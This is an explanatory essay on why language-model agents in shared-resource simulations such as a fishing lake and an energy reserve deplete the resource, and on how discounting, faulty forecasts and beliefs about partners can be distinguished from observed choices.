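# Why language-model agents neglect delayed harm: telling poor prediction, misjudged partners and low valuation apart

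## Three explanations for an agent's neglect of delayed harm

A language-model agent is a computer program that lets a large language model choose actions. The model only produces text, so the program describes a situation to it in words, reads a decision from its reply, carries out that decision and adds the result to the next description. Developers use these agents to write software and carry out tasks online, and researchers put groups of them into simulated societies to study how they treat one another and the resources they share.

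Delayed harm is a loss, to the agent or to others, that follows from an action only after some time or several rounds. Economists usually study it in a common-pool resource, a stock such as a fishing ground or a pasture that several users draw on and that regrows if they take little enough. A user who takes an extra unit keeps all of it, but every user later bears part of the lost regrowth.

An agent that overuses such a stock may look short-sighted for any of three reasons. It may have failed to predict the harm, it may have misjudged what the other users would do, or it may have got both right and given the harm little weight. These faults need different remedies, but all three can produce exactly the same catch of fish.

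### The lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation of shared resources in which most of the fifteen language models they tried used the resource up. In its simplest scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish unit by unit at random. It then reveals what each agent caught, and the agents talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody catches anything again. A run lasts at most twelve months, although the instructions tell each agent only to optimise its long-run income "over many months".

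Because the stock doubles, the group can take half of it each month without shrinking it. When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tons, or 10 for each agent, and the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100.

Suppose that one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10. The catch comes to 60, so 40 tons remain and grow to 80. Half of 80 is 40, and the sustainable share falls to 8. If the group then holds at that level, the agent has gained 10 tons at once and loses 2 tons in each of the eleven later months, 22 in all. It ends the year with 108 tons, where restraint would have brought it 120. The four others lose 88 tons between them and gain nothing. (In the last month nobody has a reason to leave fish in the water. The sums ignore this.)

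### What goes into the choice

An agent that weighed the matter explicitly would give each possible catch a score:

V(a) = Σₖ γᵏ · [ own(a, k) + w · others(a, k) ]

Here a is the catch the agent is considering, and k is the number of months from now, with 0 for the present month. The term own(a, k) is the agent's forecast of its own catch in month k if it takes a now, and others(a, k) is its forecast of what the other four will catch that month. The agent adds up the monthly values and picks the catch with the highest total.

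Both forecasts depend on what the agent expects the lake to do. Consequence prediction is the agent's forecast of how the world will respond to its action. An agent has weak foresight when that forecast is wrong or missing. Besides the doubling rule, the forecast must include some idea of how long the fishing will last. At 2 tons a month, the loss takes five later months to cancel a gain of 10 tons. An agent that expects the fishing to stop sooner does better with 20 tons, however patient it is.

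The forecasts also depend on what the agent expects other agents to do now and in response to its own action. The figure of 108 tons assumed that the group settles for 8 tons each. Suppose instead that all five agents cut back to 6 tons for a single month. They would take 30 of the 80 tons, the remaining 50 would grow to 100, and everyone could return to 10. The agent that overfished would then finish with 126 tons, more than it would have caught through restraint. If the others responded by fishing the lake out, it would get a fifth of 80 tons and then nothing, for a total of 36. So an agent can overfish because it overestimates the harm its partners will do or because it expects them to repair the damage.

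The agent's time weight is its discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome once for each month of delay. At γ = 1, a ton counts the same whenever it arrives. At γ = 0.9, a ton next month counts as 0.9 tons now, and a ton in twelve months counts as about 0.28. At γ = 0, only the present month counts.

The number w is the agent's weight on others. It is 0 if other agents' catches do not matter to the agent, and 1 if a ton in another agent's net counts as much as a ton in its own. In one variant of GovSim, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer and instructed it to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare, in effect trying to set w to 0 by prompt. Time weight and weight on others together make up value weighting, which is how much a predicted outcome counts in the choice.

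Researchers can use the formula to sort the possible causes of a choice even if the language model calculates nothing like V, so words such as "belief" have only a limited meaning here. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) use "belief" as game theorists do, to mean a probability distribution over things the agent cannot observe, such as an opponent's strategy. They note that this may not match what philosophers of mind mean by the word.

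### Three fishers who take 20 tons

To keep the comparison simple, suppose an agent can take either 10 or 20 tons this month, the other four actually take 10 each, and w is 0. At least three quite different kinds of agent would take 20.

The refill fisher is perfectly patient, but it thinks the lake returns to 100 tons whatever anyone takes. It predicts that taking 20 tons now and 10 in every later month will bring 130 tons over the year, compared with 120 for restraint, so it expects to gain 10 tons with no later loss. An agent that never considers regrowth would act the same way, though its forecast would be incomplete rather than based on a false belief.

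The distrustful fisher knows how the lake works and is just as patient, but it expects the other four to take 20 tons each, leaving 20. If it takes all 20, no fish will be left. If it takes only 10, the other 10 will double to 20 by next month, and five agents competing for them will get about 4 tons each. It would therefore give up 10 tons now to get about 4 later. Leaving more fish would not help, because each ton left in the water becomes two, and it can expect only a fifth of those.

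The impatient fisher makes no mistake about the lake or about its partners. It knows that 20 tons now will cost it 2 tons a month for eleven months. It compares the gain of 10 with

2 · (γ + γ² + … + γ¹¹)

and the loss outweighs the gain only if the sum in brackets exceeds 5. That happens when γ is above about 0.86. At a monthly factor of 0.8, the 22 lost tons count as only 7.3, and the impatient fisher takes its 20. This is heavy discounting. Even at 0.86, a ton a year away counts for about a sixth of a ton today.

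All three agents catch 20 tons, and all three leave the lake at 80. The record of the month contains nothing else.

The impatient fisher also shows that weight on the future and weight on others can substitute for each other. Its overfishing leaves the other four agents with 8 tons less a month between them. With γ at 0.8, a weight on others of only 0.1 is enough to make it fish with restraint. With full weight on others, it would do so at any discount factor above about 0.5. A single choice of 20 tons therefore does not show whether an agent discounts the future or does not care about the others.

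### Which remedy works on which fisher

It matters which explanation is correct because each calls for a largely different remedy. The table shows this month's catch after each of three remedies, assuming the agent believes what it learns.

| Agent | Learns how the lake regrows | Learns that the others will take 10 | Becomes fully patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill fisher | 10 tons | 20 tons | 20 tons |
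| Distrustful fisher | 20 tons | 10 tons | 20 tons |
| Impatient fisher | 20 tons | 20 tons | 10 tons |

The refill fisher needs a better forecast. However highly developers trained it to value the future or the other agents' welfare, it would keep taking 20 tons, because it predicts no later loss to anyone. The developers might then mistake its forecasting error for a sign that its values are hard to change.

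The distrustful fisher already knows how fish reproduce, so a lesson on that would not help. The right help depends on whether its distrust is justified. If the others take 10 tons each, accurate information, such as a record of their past catches, is enough. If they take 20, the agent has judged them correctly, and accurate information will only confirm its choice. It then needs an agreement that changes what the others do, which agents can try to reach in GovSim's monthly talks.

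This agent is an awkward case because more concern for others does change its catch. The 10 tons it could leave behind would grow to 20, and its partners would get about 16 of those. The agent therefore holds back once w, its concern for others, exceeds 0.375. The developers would see the restraint they wanted, but the agent would still think its partners were stripping the lake. Partners who really were stripping it would take most of the fish the agent saved.

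The impatient fisher needs an objective with a higher γ or a higher w. Forecasting tools, or a promise from the others to keep to 10 tons, would not change its choice, because it has already taken that information into account. At γ = 0.8, the fisher prefers 20 tons by a margin of about 2.7, so an agreement that fines it 3 tons in the same month would stop it. The fine moves part of the loss into the present but doesn't change the agent's values, so it will overfish again wherever nobody collects fines.

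### When the choice does not follow from the forecast

Taking 20 tons is sensible for each of the three fishers, given what it expects and values. If we ask which of the three explanations is true, we assume that the agent chooses this way. But an agent might forecast 120 tons from restraint and 108 from overfishing, care about every month equally, and still take 20 tons. This is a belief-to-action failure, in which the agent's own forecasts and values support a better choice than the one it makes.

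Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* as the value of the best action minus the value of the action the agent chose, both calculated under the agent's own estimated beliefs. In the fishery, the gap is the highest V minus the V of the actual catch, using the agent's own forecasts and weights. It is zero for the refill, distrustful and impatient fishers, and 12 tons for the agent that knows better and takes 20 tons anyway.

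Language models seem to fail in this way. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave the model Gemma2 27B a row of buttons, each with an unknown average payoff. They told it to score the buttons by a standard method that adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and then to act on the scores. The model's written calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Gemma2 27B is a medium-sized model from 2024, so the percentages may not carry over to newer and larger ones. A mistaken forecast is still a poor explanation for the model's choices, because the instructions told it to follow its scores.

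Okcu and colleagues found a starker version in a small maze. In three illustrative cases, the model gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way. They asked for the reports in separate queries, so the cases show that the model could work out that the direction was blocked, but not whether it had done so when it chose the move. Sobotka and colleagues studied games against opponents and found that models often missed the action with the highest payoff even when their own beliefs about the opponent implied it, partly because they consistently favoured particular action letters. A fishing agent with this bias might take 20 tons because that option was labelled A.

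Such an agent already has the right forecast, the right view of its partners and enough patience, so nothing in the table would help it. The repair has to come at the step from forecast to action. Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap by fine-tuning models with rewards on their own written reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes using an ordinary program to run a procedure that a model can write down correctly but cannot carry out. An analyst who assumes that every catch is the best one for some set of beliefs and values will misdiagnose such an agent, because a 20-ton slip will look the same as a discount factor below 0.86.

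### Two meanings of "myopia"

Researchers often call neglect of delayed harm "myopia", a word that covers both the refill fisher and the impatient one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, a myopic agent is usually one with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0). It may foresee next month accurately but gives it no weight. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, instead use the word for imperfect foresight in people who may be perfectly patient. Their example is a driver who sees a pothole ahead, underestimates its size and hits it. This mistake gives no reason to think the driver cared less about the impact because it lay in the future.

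The confusion between poor prediction and low valuation is old. Gabaix and Laibson quote the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that we see future pleasures on a diminished scale. Pigou was describing faulty foresight, but economists have mostly modelled the resulting behaviour as a preference for the present. Gabaix and Laibson show formally that a patient agent with noisy forecasts can behave as if it discounted the future.

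They also cite Blanchard and Hayden's experiment with monkeys. In an abstract choice task on a screen, the animals acted as if a reward lost 10% of its value with every second of delay. When the experimenters turned the choice into a search for food with the same timing, the monkeys discounted very little. Their patience had presumably not changed between the two tasks, and Blanchard and Hayden concluded that the animals had trouble understanding the first one.

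Some AI safety researchers call a language model myopic if it chooses each word only to do well on that word, regardless of the words after it. Such a model may still predict several words ahead, because it needs some forecast of the coming noun to choose between "a" and "an".

The two meanings also lead to different advice. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, discounting that comes from poor foresight disappears once the agent has full information. Their agents do not want to bind themselves in advance, because they have no self-control problem. Piatti and colleagues also point to poor foresight when they suggest that overfishing may come from an "inability to mentally simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions". That would fit the refill fisher, but not the impatient fisher, who simulates those effects correctly and still takes 20 tons.

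## Theory: what choices alone can reveal

One month's catch is not enough to tell the three fishers apart. A researcher could collect far more data by watching an agent in thousands of lakes, until they knew exactly how often it makes each choice in each situation. Econometricians study whether even that much data could, in principle, single out one explanation among several. They call this the question of identification.

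Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, define two explanations as observationally equivalent if they predict the same choice probabilities in every situation. The data identify a model only if no two different versions of it are equivalent. More data will make the estimated probabilities more precise, but will never separate equivalent explanations.

### Three causes, one discount factor

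Take a harm of size h that arrives t rounds from now. An agent with discount factor γ counts it as γᵗ · h.

Suppose the agent also doubts that the resource will survive the other agents. If it puts the chance of survival at s in each round, the harm matters only with probability sᵗ, because nobody loses future catches from a lake that others have already emptied. Suppose, finally, that the agent's forecast of its own effect fades with distance, and that each further round shrinks the predicted harm by a factor φ. A true harm of h then enters the forecast as φᵗ · h. Together, the three factors give

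γᵗ · sᵗ · φᵗ · h = (γ · s · φ)ᵗ · h

Even if the researcher knows h, choices reveal only the product in brackets. An agent with γ = 0.95, s = 0.947 and perfect forecasts (φ = 1) acts like one with γ = 0.90 that also forecasts perfectly and fully trusts its partners (s = 1), since 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90. A perfectly patient and trusting agent (γ = s = 1) also acts this way if its forecast loses a tenth of the harm with every round (φ = 0.90).

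The product is the as-if discount factor, meaning the discount factor at which an optimiser would behave as the agent does, whatever the real cause of the agent's behaviour. In the lake, an optimiser overfishes once this factor falls below about 0.86. The impatient fisher falls below that threshold because γ is 0.8, the refill fisher because φ is 0, and the distrustful fisher because s is close to 0. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses similar as-if wording when it reports that the agents that ran down a shared energy reserve behaved "like impatient optimisers" at the level of the public trajectory.

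Constant factors are a simplification. An agent might expect the lake to collapse in exactly the third month, or forecast two months well and nothing beyond them. Different causes can also produce the same shape of decline, so the shape alone may not reveal the cause. For example, a perfectly patient agent might think it equally likely that its partners are reliable and the lake will certainly survive, or that they are reckless and the lake has a 50% chance of surviving each month. It would then expect the lake to survive one month with probability 75%, two months with 62.5% and three with about 56%. The weight it places on the future would fall by a quarter in the first month, a sixth in the second and a tenth in the third. Hyperbolic discounting, which researchers usually treat as a fact about how people value time, also produces a steep early drop that flattens out.

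### Recovering a discount factor

The product was at least recoverable because h was known. Usually the researcher also has to infer what the agent values, and Magnac and Thesmar showed how much this limits what choices can reveal.

Magnac and Thesmar's agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options, and each choice affects the situation it faces next. It always takes the option with the highest total value, which includes a random taste for each option that changes every period. These random tastes make its choices vary, so how often it chooses each option reveals how much it prefers one to another. Magnac and Thesmar also assume "perfect expectations": the agent knows the true probabilities of everything that can follow from its choice. This assumption rules out the refill fisher and the distrustful one.

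Even so, the choices do not identify the discount factor. Once a researcher has fixed the distribution of the random tastes and the value of one reference option, exactly one set of values for the other options will reproduce the observed choices for any given discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar credit the econometrician Charles Manski with the implication that every forward-looking model has an equivalent with a discount factor of zero.

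In the lake example, a fisher with γ = 0.9 counts the eleven monthly losses of 2 tons as equal to losing 12.4 tons now. This outweighs the immediate gain of 10 tons, so the fisher prefers restraint by a margin of 2.4 tons. Another fisher might have γ = 0 but dislike large catches as much as losing 12.4 tons immediately. It would prefer restraint by the same margin, even though it gives future losses no weight.

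Assumptions about what an agent values can make it possible to infer its discount factor from its choices. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) reports that Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) obtained a single discount factor by assuming that the agent's utility follows a particular mathematical form. In GovSim, where each agent is instructed to optimise its income, an analyst can reasonably set utility equal to tons of fish, but the fitted discount factor will be wrong if the agent also values looking fair.

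Abbring and Daljord study a less demanding assumption, which economists call an exclusion restriction. The researcher finds two situations in which an option brings the same benefit now but leads to different futures. If the agent chooses differently in the two situations, it must give the future some weight.

One of their examples comes from American drug insurance. Patients pay 25% of their drug costs until their yearly spending reaches $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who has spent $2,400 pays the same for today's prescription as one who has spent $1,000, but will soon pay four times as much. A patient who looks ahead economises before reaching the threshold, while a myopic patient does so only after crossing it. In another example, drivers buy petrol more often as their loyalty points approach the number needed for a reward, although the points don't change how much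 petrol they need.

Abbring and Daljord proved that one such comparison usually narrows the discount factor to a few candidates, not to a single value as many economists had assumed. In a numerical example with two options and three situations, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data exactly. This can happen because the discount factor sets how much the agent cares about the next period and also affects how much is at stake there, since the value of the next period includes everything after it. An impatient agent can therefore respond to a large difference in next-period value exactly as a patient one responds to a small difference. Only one candidate remains if the effects of a choice fade quickly enough, but a large catch can affect a lake for months.

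Abbring and Daljord, like Magnac and Thesmar, assume that agents have correct expectations. Suppose a researcher uses their method without being sure that this holds, and offers an agent two lakes that each contain 100 tons of fish today. The fish double in one lake, and a hatchery refills the other to 100 tons every month. Today's catch is worth the same in both, and only the future differs. The impatient fisher takes 20 tons from each lake. The refill fisher does the same because it thinks every lake has a hatchery, and the distrustful fisher does so because it expects its partners to leave nothing behind. A researcher who assumed correct expectations would report the same low range of discount factors for all three. The comparison reveals the product γ · s · φ, and the researcher can infer patience from it only by assuming that expectations are correct.

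### When players may be wrong about each other

Most economic models of games assume that each player correctly predicts how likely the others are to take each action. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, allow these beliefs to be wrong, but they also rely on an exclusion restriction. In a later paper on competing firms, Aguirregabiria describes the variable this restriction requires as one that affects a firm's own cost or revenue but has no direct effect on other firms' profits. If a firm changes its plans when a rival's costs rise, it must be because it expects the rival to act differently.

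The logic is easiest to see with one partner and a single month. Write the fisher's margin in favour of restraint as

M(z) = A + B · b(z)

Here z is the price the partner pays for fuel, and b(z) is how likely the fisher thinks the partner is to hold back at that price. A is the margin if the partner is certain to overfish, and B is how much the margin rises if the partner is instead certain to hold back. The researcher knows neither A nor B. The fuel price appears only inside b because the fisher does not pay it.

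Suppose the partner actually holds back 20% of the time when fuel is cheap, 50% when it is moderately priced and 80% when it is expensive. If the fisher's beliefs are correct, its margin at the moderate price must lie halfway between the other two, whatever A and B are. If the three margins are instead −3, −2 and +3 tons, the middle one is only a sixth of the way from the lowest to the highest, so the researcher can conclude that at least one of the beliefs is wrong without knowing anything about the fisher's values.

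To learn what the fisher believes, the researcher needs to know its beliefs at two of the prices from another source. If they know that its beliefs are correct when fuel is cheap and when it is expensive, they can solve for B = 10 and A = −5. The fisher's belief at the middle price must then be 30%, while the true figure is 50%. Aguirregabiria and Magesan prove a general version of both steps, which also requires two known beliefs. They found evidence of biased beliefs in their data, and assuming unbiased ones would have distorted their estimates of how competition affected the firms.

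The method is harder to apply to language-model agents than to firms. A firm presumably does not care how much its rival pays for fuel, but an agent with a positive weight on others might fish less out of sympathy when its partner's costs rise. The fuel price would then enter A as well as b, and the calculation would fail.

### When the agent may not be rational

All the results so far assume that the agent picks the option that is best under its beliefs, apart from some random variation. Language models often fail to do that, even when they have worked out the right answer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skills, mistakes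 and biases. An observer who knows the environment and everything the agent would do in it has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is almost trivial, because for any behaviour, some planner produces it whatever the reward. An agent that always takes 20 tons may want the lake to flourish but have a planner that takes 20 tons whatever the agent wants.

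Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. One of the shortest descriptions always combines a greedy planner, which considers only the immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else. Complete myopia is therefore among the simplest explanations of any behaviour, even that of an agent that saves fish for years. Preferring simplicity also fails to distinguish the agent's goals from their opposites, because an agent that is good at getting what it wants behaves exactly like one that wants the reverse and is equally bad at getting it, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

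These results about length hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that the explanation people would find sensible is longer than the absurd ones. The first theorem doesn't depend on the language or on these informal arguments, and it still applies if we observe the agent in more environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must make assumptions about what a roughly rational agent looks like, as people do when they judge one another. Taking a fishing agent's stated forecast at face value requires such an assumption, because stating a forecast is also behaviour.

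An agent can plan rationally in several ways if its discounting is not exponential, meaning that γ is not the same for every round. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. The agent divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. Before the agent joins, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After the agent joins, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

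The agent's behavior depends on how it deals with this change of mind. A "resolute" agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A "naïve" agent joins without foreseeing that it will change its mind, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the change and never joins. All three have the same rewards and discounting, so an agent's forecast of its own later conduct is another hidden cause. A fisher that expects to strip the lake next month has little reason to spare it now, much like one that expects its partners to strip it.

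Skalse and Abate then consider an observer who has unlimited data and already knows how the agent discounts, which kind of planner it is and how noisy its choices are. The agent's rewards would still be ambiguous. They prove that, for nearly every task that ends within a fixed number of steps, the same behaviour fits at least two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour if the agent gave the next step a different weight. An observer who knows exactly how impatient an agent is may therefore be unable to work out from its choices what it would do if training made it more patient.

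### Variables that move one component

The results on discount factors and on beliefs about rivals suggest the same method. A researcher can separate one component from the rest using a variable known to affect only that component. That knowledge has to come from a source other than the choices.

For each component of the lake problem, the table lists a candidate and the fisher that would respond to it by cutting its catch from 20 tons to 10. As before, this assumes that the agents believe what they learn and that the other four will in fact take 10 tons each.

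| Component | Variable | Who cuts back to 10 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence prediction | A chart of how much regrows from each amount left in the lake | Refill fisher |
| Beliefs about other agents | A rise in the other fishers' fuel price, large enough to make overfishing unprofitable for them | Distrustful fisher |
| Time weight | A guaranteed two-month delay in payment for this month's catch | Impatient fisher |
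| Weight on others | A village that depends on the lake but never fishes it | None, as w is 0 for all three |

The time weight γ takes the most care to isolate, because the delay t is an exponent on all three factors in the product (γ · s · φ)ᵗ. If the harm arrives later, the agent discounts it more, but also forecasts it less well, and its partners have more time to make it irrelevant. Delaying the payment instead tests γ alone, because the fish are already caught and the money is certain. A two-month delay multiplies the payment's value by γ². For the impatient fisher, whose γ is 0.8, the extra 10 tons are then worth only 6.4, which is less than the 7.3 at which it values the later losses. The other two fishers are perfectly patient, so the delay does not change what the payment is worth to them.

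A variable that sets one component to a known value is even more useful. Suppose an agent's choices imply an as-if discount factor of 0.90. The researcher convinces the agent that nobody else can affect the lake, which sets s to 1, and the discount factor rises to 0.95. The agent's doubts about its partners must then have contributed a factor of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947. If the discount factor stays at 0.95 after the researcher supplies a correct forecast, then γ is 0.95.

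A lack of response is harder to interpret. The components multiply, so when one is zero, we cannot infer the others from the agent's choices. An agent that expects the lake to refill itself sees no later loss for its partners to affect, so it will not respond to news about them even if it distrusts them. Its lack of response does not show that it trusts them.

### Why prompts rarely move only one

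The drug-insurance example works because researchers did not write the price schedule and patients had no reason to read it as advice. A language-model agent, however, learns about its lake, its partners and its goals from text the experimenter wrote, so any added text may change what it learns about more than one of these.

If an agent catches fewer fish after being told to "think about the long-term health of the lake", the change is compatible with any of the three explanations. The instruction could improve the agent's forecast by reminding it that fish can run out. The agent could also infer what the experimenter wants, and so change how much weight it gives to the future or to others. If it assumes that its partners received the same instruction, it will expect them to fish less. That expectation would probably be correct in self-play, where every agent is a copy of the same model and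 usually gets the same text, so the partners' behaviour would change along with the agent's beliefs about them.

More specific wording only partly solves the problem. Piatti and colleagues meant to change w when they told GovSim's newcomer to be selfish, but a model might also conclude that it is playing against rivals and expect less restraint from them. Even the regrowth chart, which contains only biology, gives a model reason to think that regrowth matters to whoever wrote the prompt.

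Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) formalize this difficulty in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a study of whether models' stated beliefs fit their choices. If the text an agent reads can change its preferences as well as its beliefs, no observation can show which of the two a given text changed. They therefore assume that preferences depend only on the action and the true state of the world, and count any remaining influence of the text as belief. This assumption is sensible for a medical diagnosis, where the text describes a patient, but riskier in a fishery, where the text may also include instructions on how the agent should behave.

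A researcher can at least check whether a variable works as assumed. Abbring and Daljord note that each exclusion restriction yields its own equation for the discount factor, and that the true value must solve all of them. Data can therefore contradict the restrictions, whereas the unrestricted model can fit any choices. The same check works for prompts. If a regrowth chart and a month of solo practice fishing both correct the agent's forecast and do nothing else, the as-if discount factor should be the same after either one. If it differs, at least one of them changed something else or failed to correct the forecast.

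## Discount rates fitted to the behaviour of agent groups

Researchers can fit an as-if discount factor to a group of agents as well as to a single agent. They compare how fast the group runs down a resource with how fast optimisers with various discount factors would, and look for the closest match. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made this comparison in July 2026 for groups of four language-model agents that shared an energy reserve.

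### The reserve

Each agent manages a household that has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. The agent can cut the night's demand by up to 3 kWh, and it can store the daytime surplus in the household's own battery or contribute it to the shared reserve. At night, the household drains its battery and then requests energy from the reserve. If the total requested exceeds the reserve, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid, which is expensive.

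A household that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four together are short by 11 kWh. (The first night is easier, because the batteries start partly charged.) The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30. Each day it regrows by

r · S · (1 − S / K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is a growth rate. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and it peaks at half capacity, where it equals rK/4. Heavy use also wears the reserve out, which slowly lowers K.

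The demand-to-yield ratio, ρ, is the nightly shortfall divided by this peak regrowth. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the shortfall at 11 kWh and changed only r, which gave peaks of 13.75, 11, 10 and 9.17 kWh and ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. When ρ is above 1, the households cannot keep meeting all their demand from the reserve. Even at ρ = 1.2, though, the group only has to use 1.83 kWh less a night to preserve the reserve, or about 0.46 kWh less per household, ignoring wear.

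Each run lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of one model: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. A fifth condition, fast renewal, raised peak regrowth to 13.5 kWh and the shortfall to 16.2 kWh, which kept ρ at 1.2. A sixth repeated the original ρ = 1.2 condition with more reasoning effort. Each model had ten runs in each of the six conditions, for a total of 180.

Their main measure is the reserve gap, which is the reserve's nightly shortfall below half capacity, as a fraction of half capacity, averaged over the 24 nights. Nights when the reserve is above half capacity count as zero. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half capacity, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The table gives the mean gaps at low reasoning effort, next to those of a calculated benchmark called open access.

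| Condition | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Open access, γ = 0.90 | Open access, γ = 0.92 | Open access, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ρ = 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0.042 | 0.000 |
| ρ = 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.326 | 0.000 |
| ρ = 1.2, fast renewal | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

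The models depleted the reserve when it could not cover the shortfall and otherwise left it alone. In the original ρ = 1.2 condition, 29 of the 30 low-effort runs nearly emptied it. The same households bore the consequences later, buying 93% to 99% of their grid energy in the second half of the run.

### The two benchmarks

In both benchmarks, a household loses one point for each kilowatt-hour it draws from the grid and half a point for each kilowatt-hour it switches off, and γ discounts losses in later rounds. In the social-planner benchmark, a single planner chooses one policy for all four households to get the best total score. In the open-access benchmark, each household tries to improve only its own score, and a computer searches for a stable outcome, in which no household can gain more than a small margin by changing only its own policy.

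At γ = 0.95, the planner's gap is zero in every condition, so the depletion was avoidable. The open-access gap is also zero, so selfish households need not drain the reserve if they are patient enough. At γ = 0.90, they do drain it. By comparing gaps, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put Grok's γ at about 0.90, Gemini's at 0.90 to 0.91 and GPT's at 0.91 to 0.92. Each model's estimate falls in the same range at ρ = 1.1 and ρ = 1.2, which suggests that it reflects a real property of the model.

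They say they are not estimating an internal discount factor. They think limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same pattern, and that the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### A rule without a discount factor

A very simple rule fits Grok at least as well. The household stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off, and requests whatever it still lacks that night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report a test of this rule, but its results can be worked out by hand from their published equations. The rule produces no gap at ρ = 0.8 or 1.0. It produces gaps of about 0.36 at ρ = 1.1 (Grok's was 0.355), 0.58 at ρ = 1.2 (Grok's was 0.576) and, if the batteries start with the same charge there, 0.72 under fast renewal (Grok's was 0.717). At ρ = 1.2 the rule empties the reserve in round 14,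 and Grok first emptied it in round 14.3 on average.

The match with γ = 0.90 probably sets only an upper limit on Grok's discount factor. At ρ = 1.1 and 1.2, the open-access gaps for 0.90 are almost identical to the rule's, so the benchmark's households are probably already requesting everything they lack, and less patient households could not drain the reserve any faster. Any discount factor from 0 to 0.90 would then fit Grok in these two conditions. Under fast renewal, Grok's gap is 0.717 and the benchmark's at 0.90 is only 0.193, which suggests a lower discount factor.

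GPT and Gemini are harder to fit with a single discount factor, γ. In the two main scarcity conditions, they look like optimisers with a γ between 0.90 and 0.92, but under fast renewal the fit would require a γ below 0.90. If the fitted γ measured a stable level of patience, it should not depend on how quickly the reserve regrows.

A model's discount rate should not change much from one game to another. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write complete strategies for a different common-pool resource game, under either a selfish or a collective instruction. In groups of four, the strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite achieved good welfare even when all four were selfish. The game differs in too many ways for a direct comparison, but this result gives little support to the idea that Gemini is impatient by nature.

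We cannot tell from the simple rule why Grok behaved as it did. The refill fisher, the distrustful fisher and the impatient fisher could each have a reason to follow it, and so could an agent that only balances tonight's supply and demand and makes no forecast.

Groups can also act quite differently without this showing in the reserve's path. Over the first twelve rounds at ρ = 1.2, Gemini's requests averaged 1.48 times peak regrowth and Grok's averaged 1.11, yet Gemini's gap was smaller. If households store their whole surplus, their requests can total at most 1.2 times peak regrowth. Gemini's households must therefore have stored less, and they presumably gave part of their surplus to the reserve before drawing on the reserve again.

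### What the agents did not know

The agents never learn that a run lasts 24 rounds. The prompt asks them to maintain their own supply "for as long as the run lasts", and they see only the current round number. Uncertainty about when the run will end can make them discount later rounds, just as the risk that the lake will collapse can. A perfectly patient agent that believes the run has a 10% chance of stopping after each round expects ten rounds on average and acts as if γ were 0.90. At a 6% chance, it expects about 17 rounds and acts as if γ were 0.94, which is high enough for the open-access households to conserve the reserve in every condition. So whether agents expect ten rounds or seventeen could be enough to determine whether they drain the reserve or conserve it.

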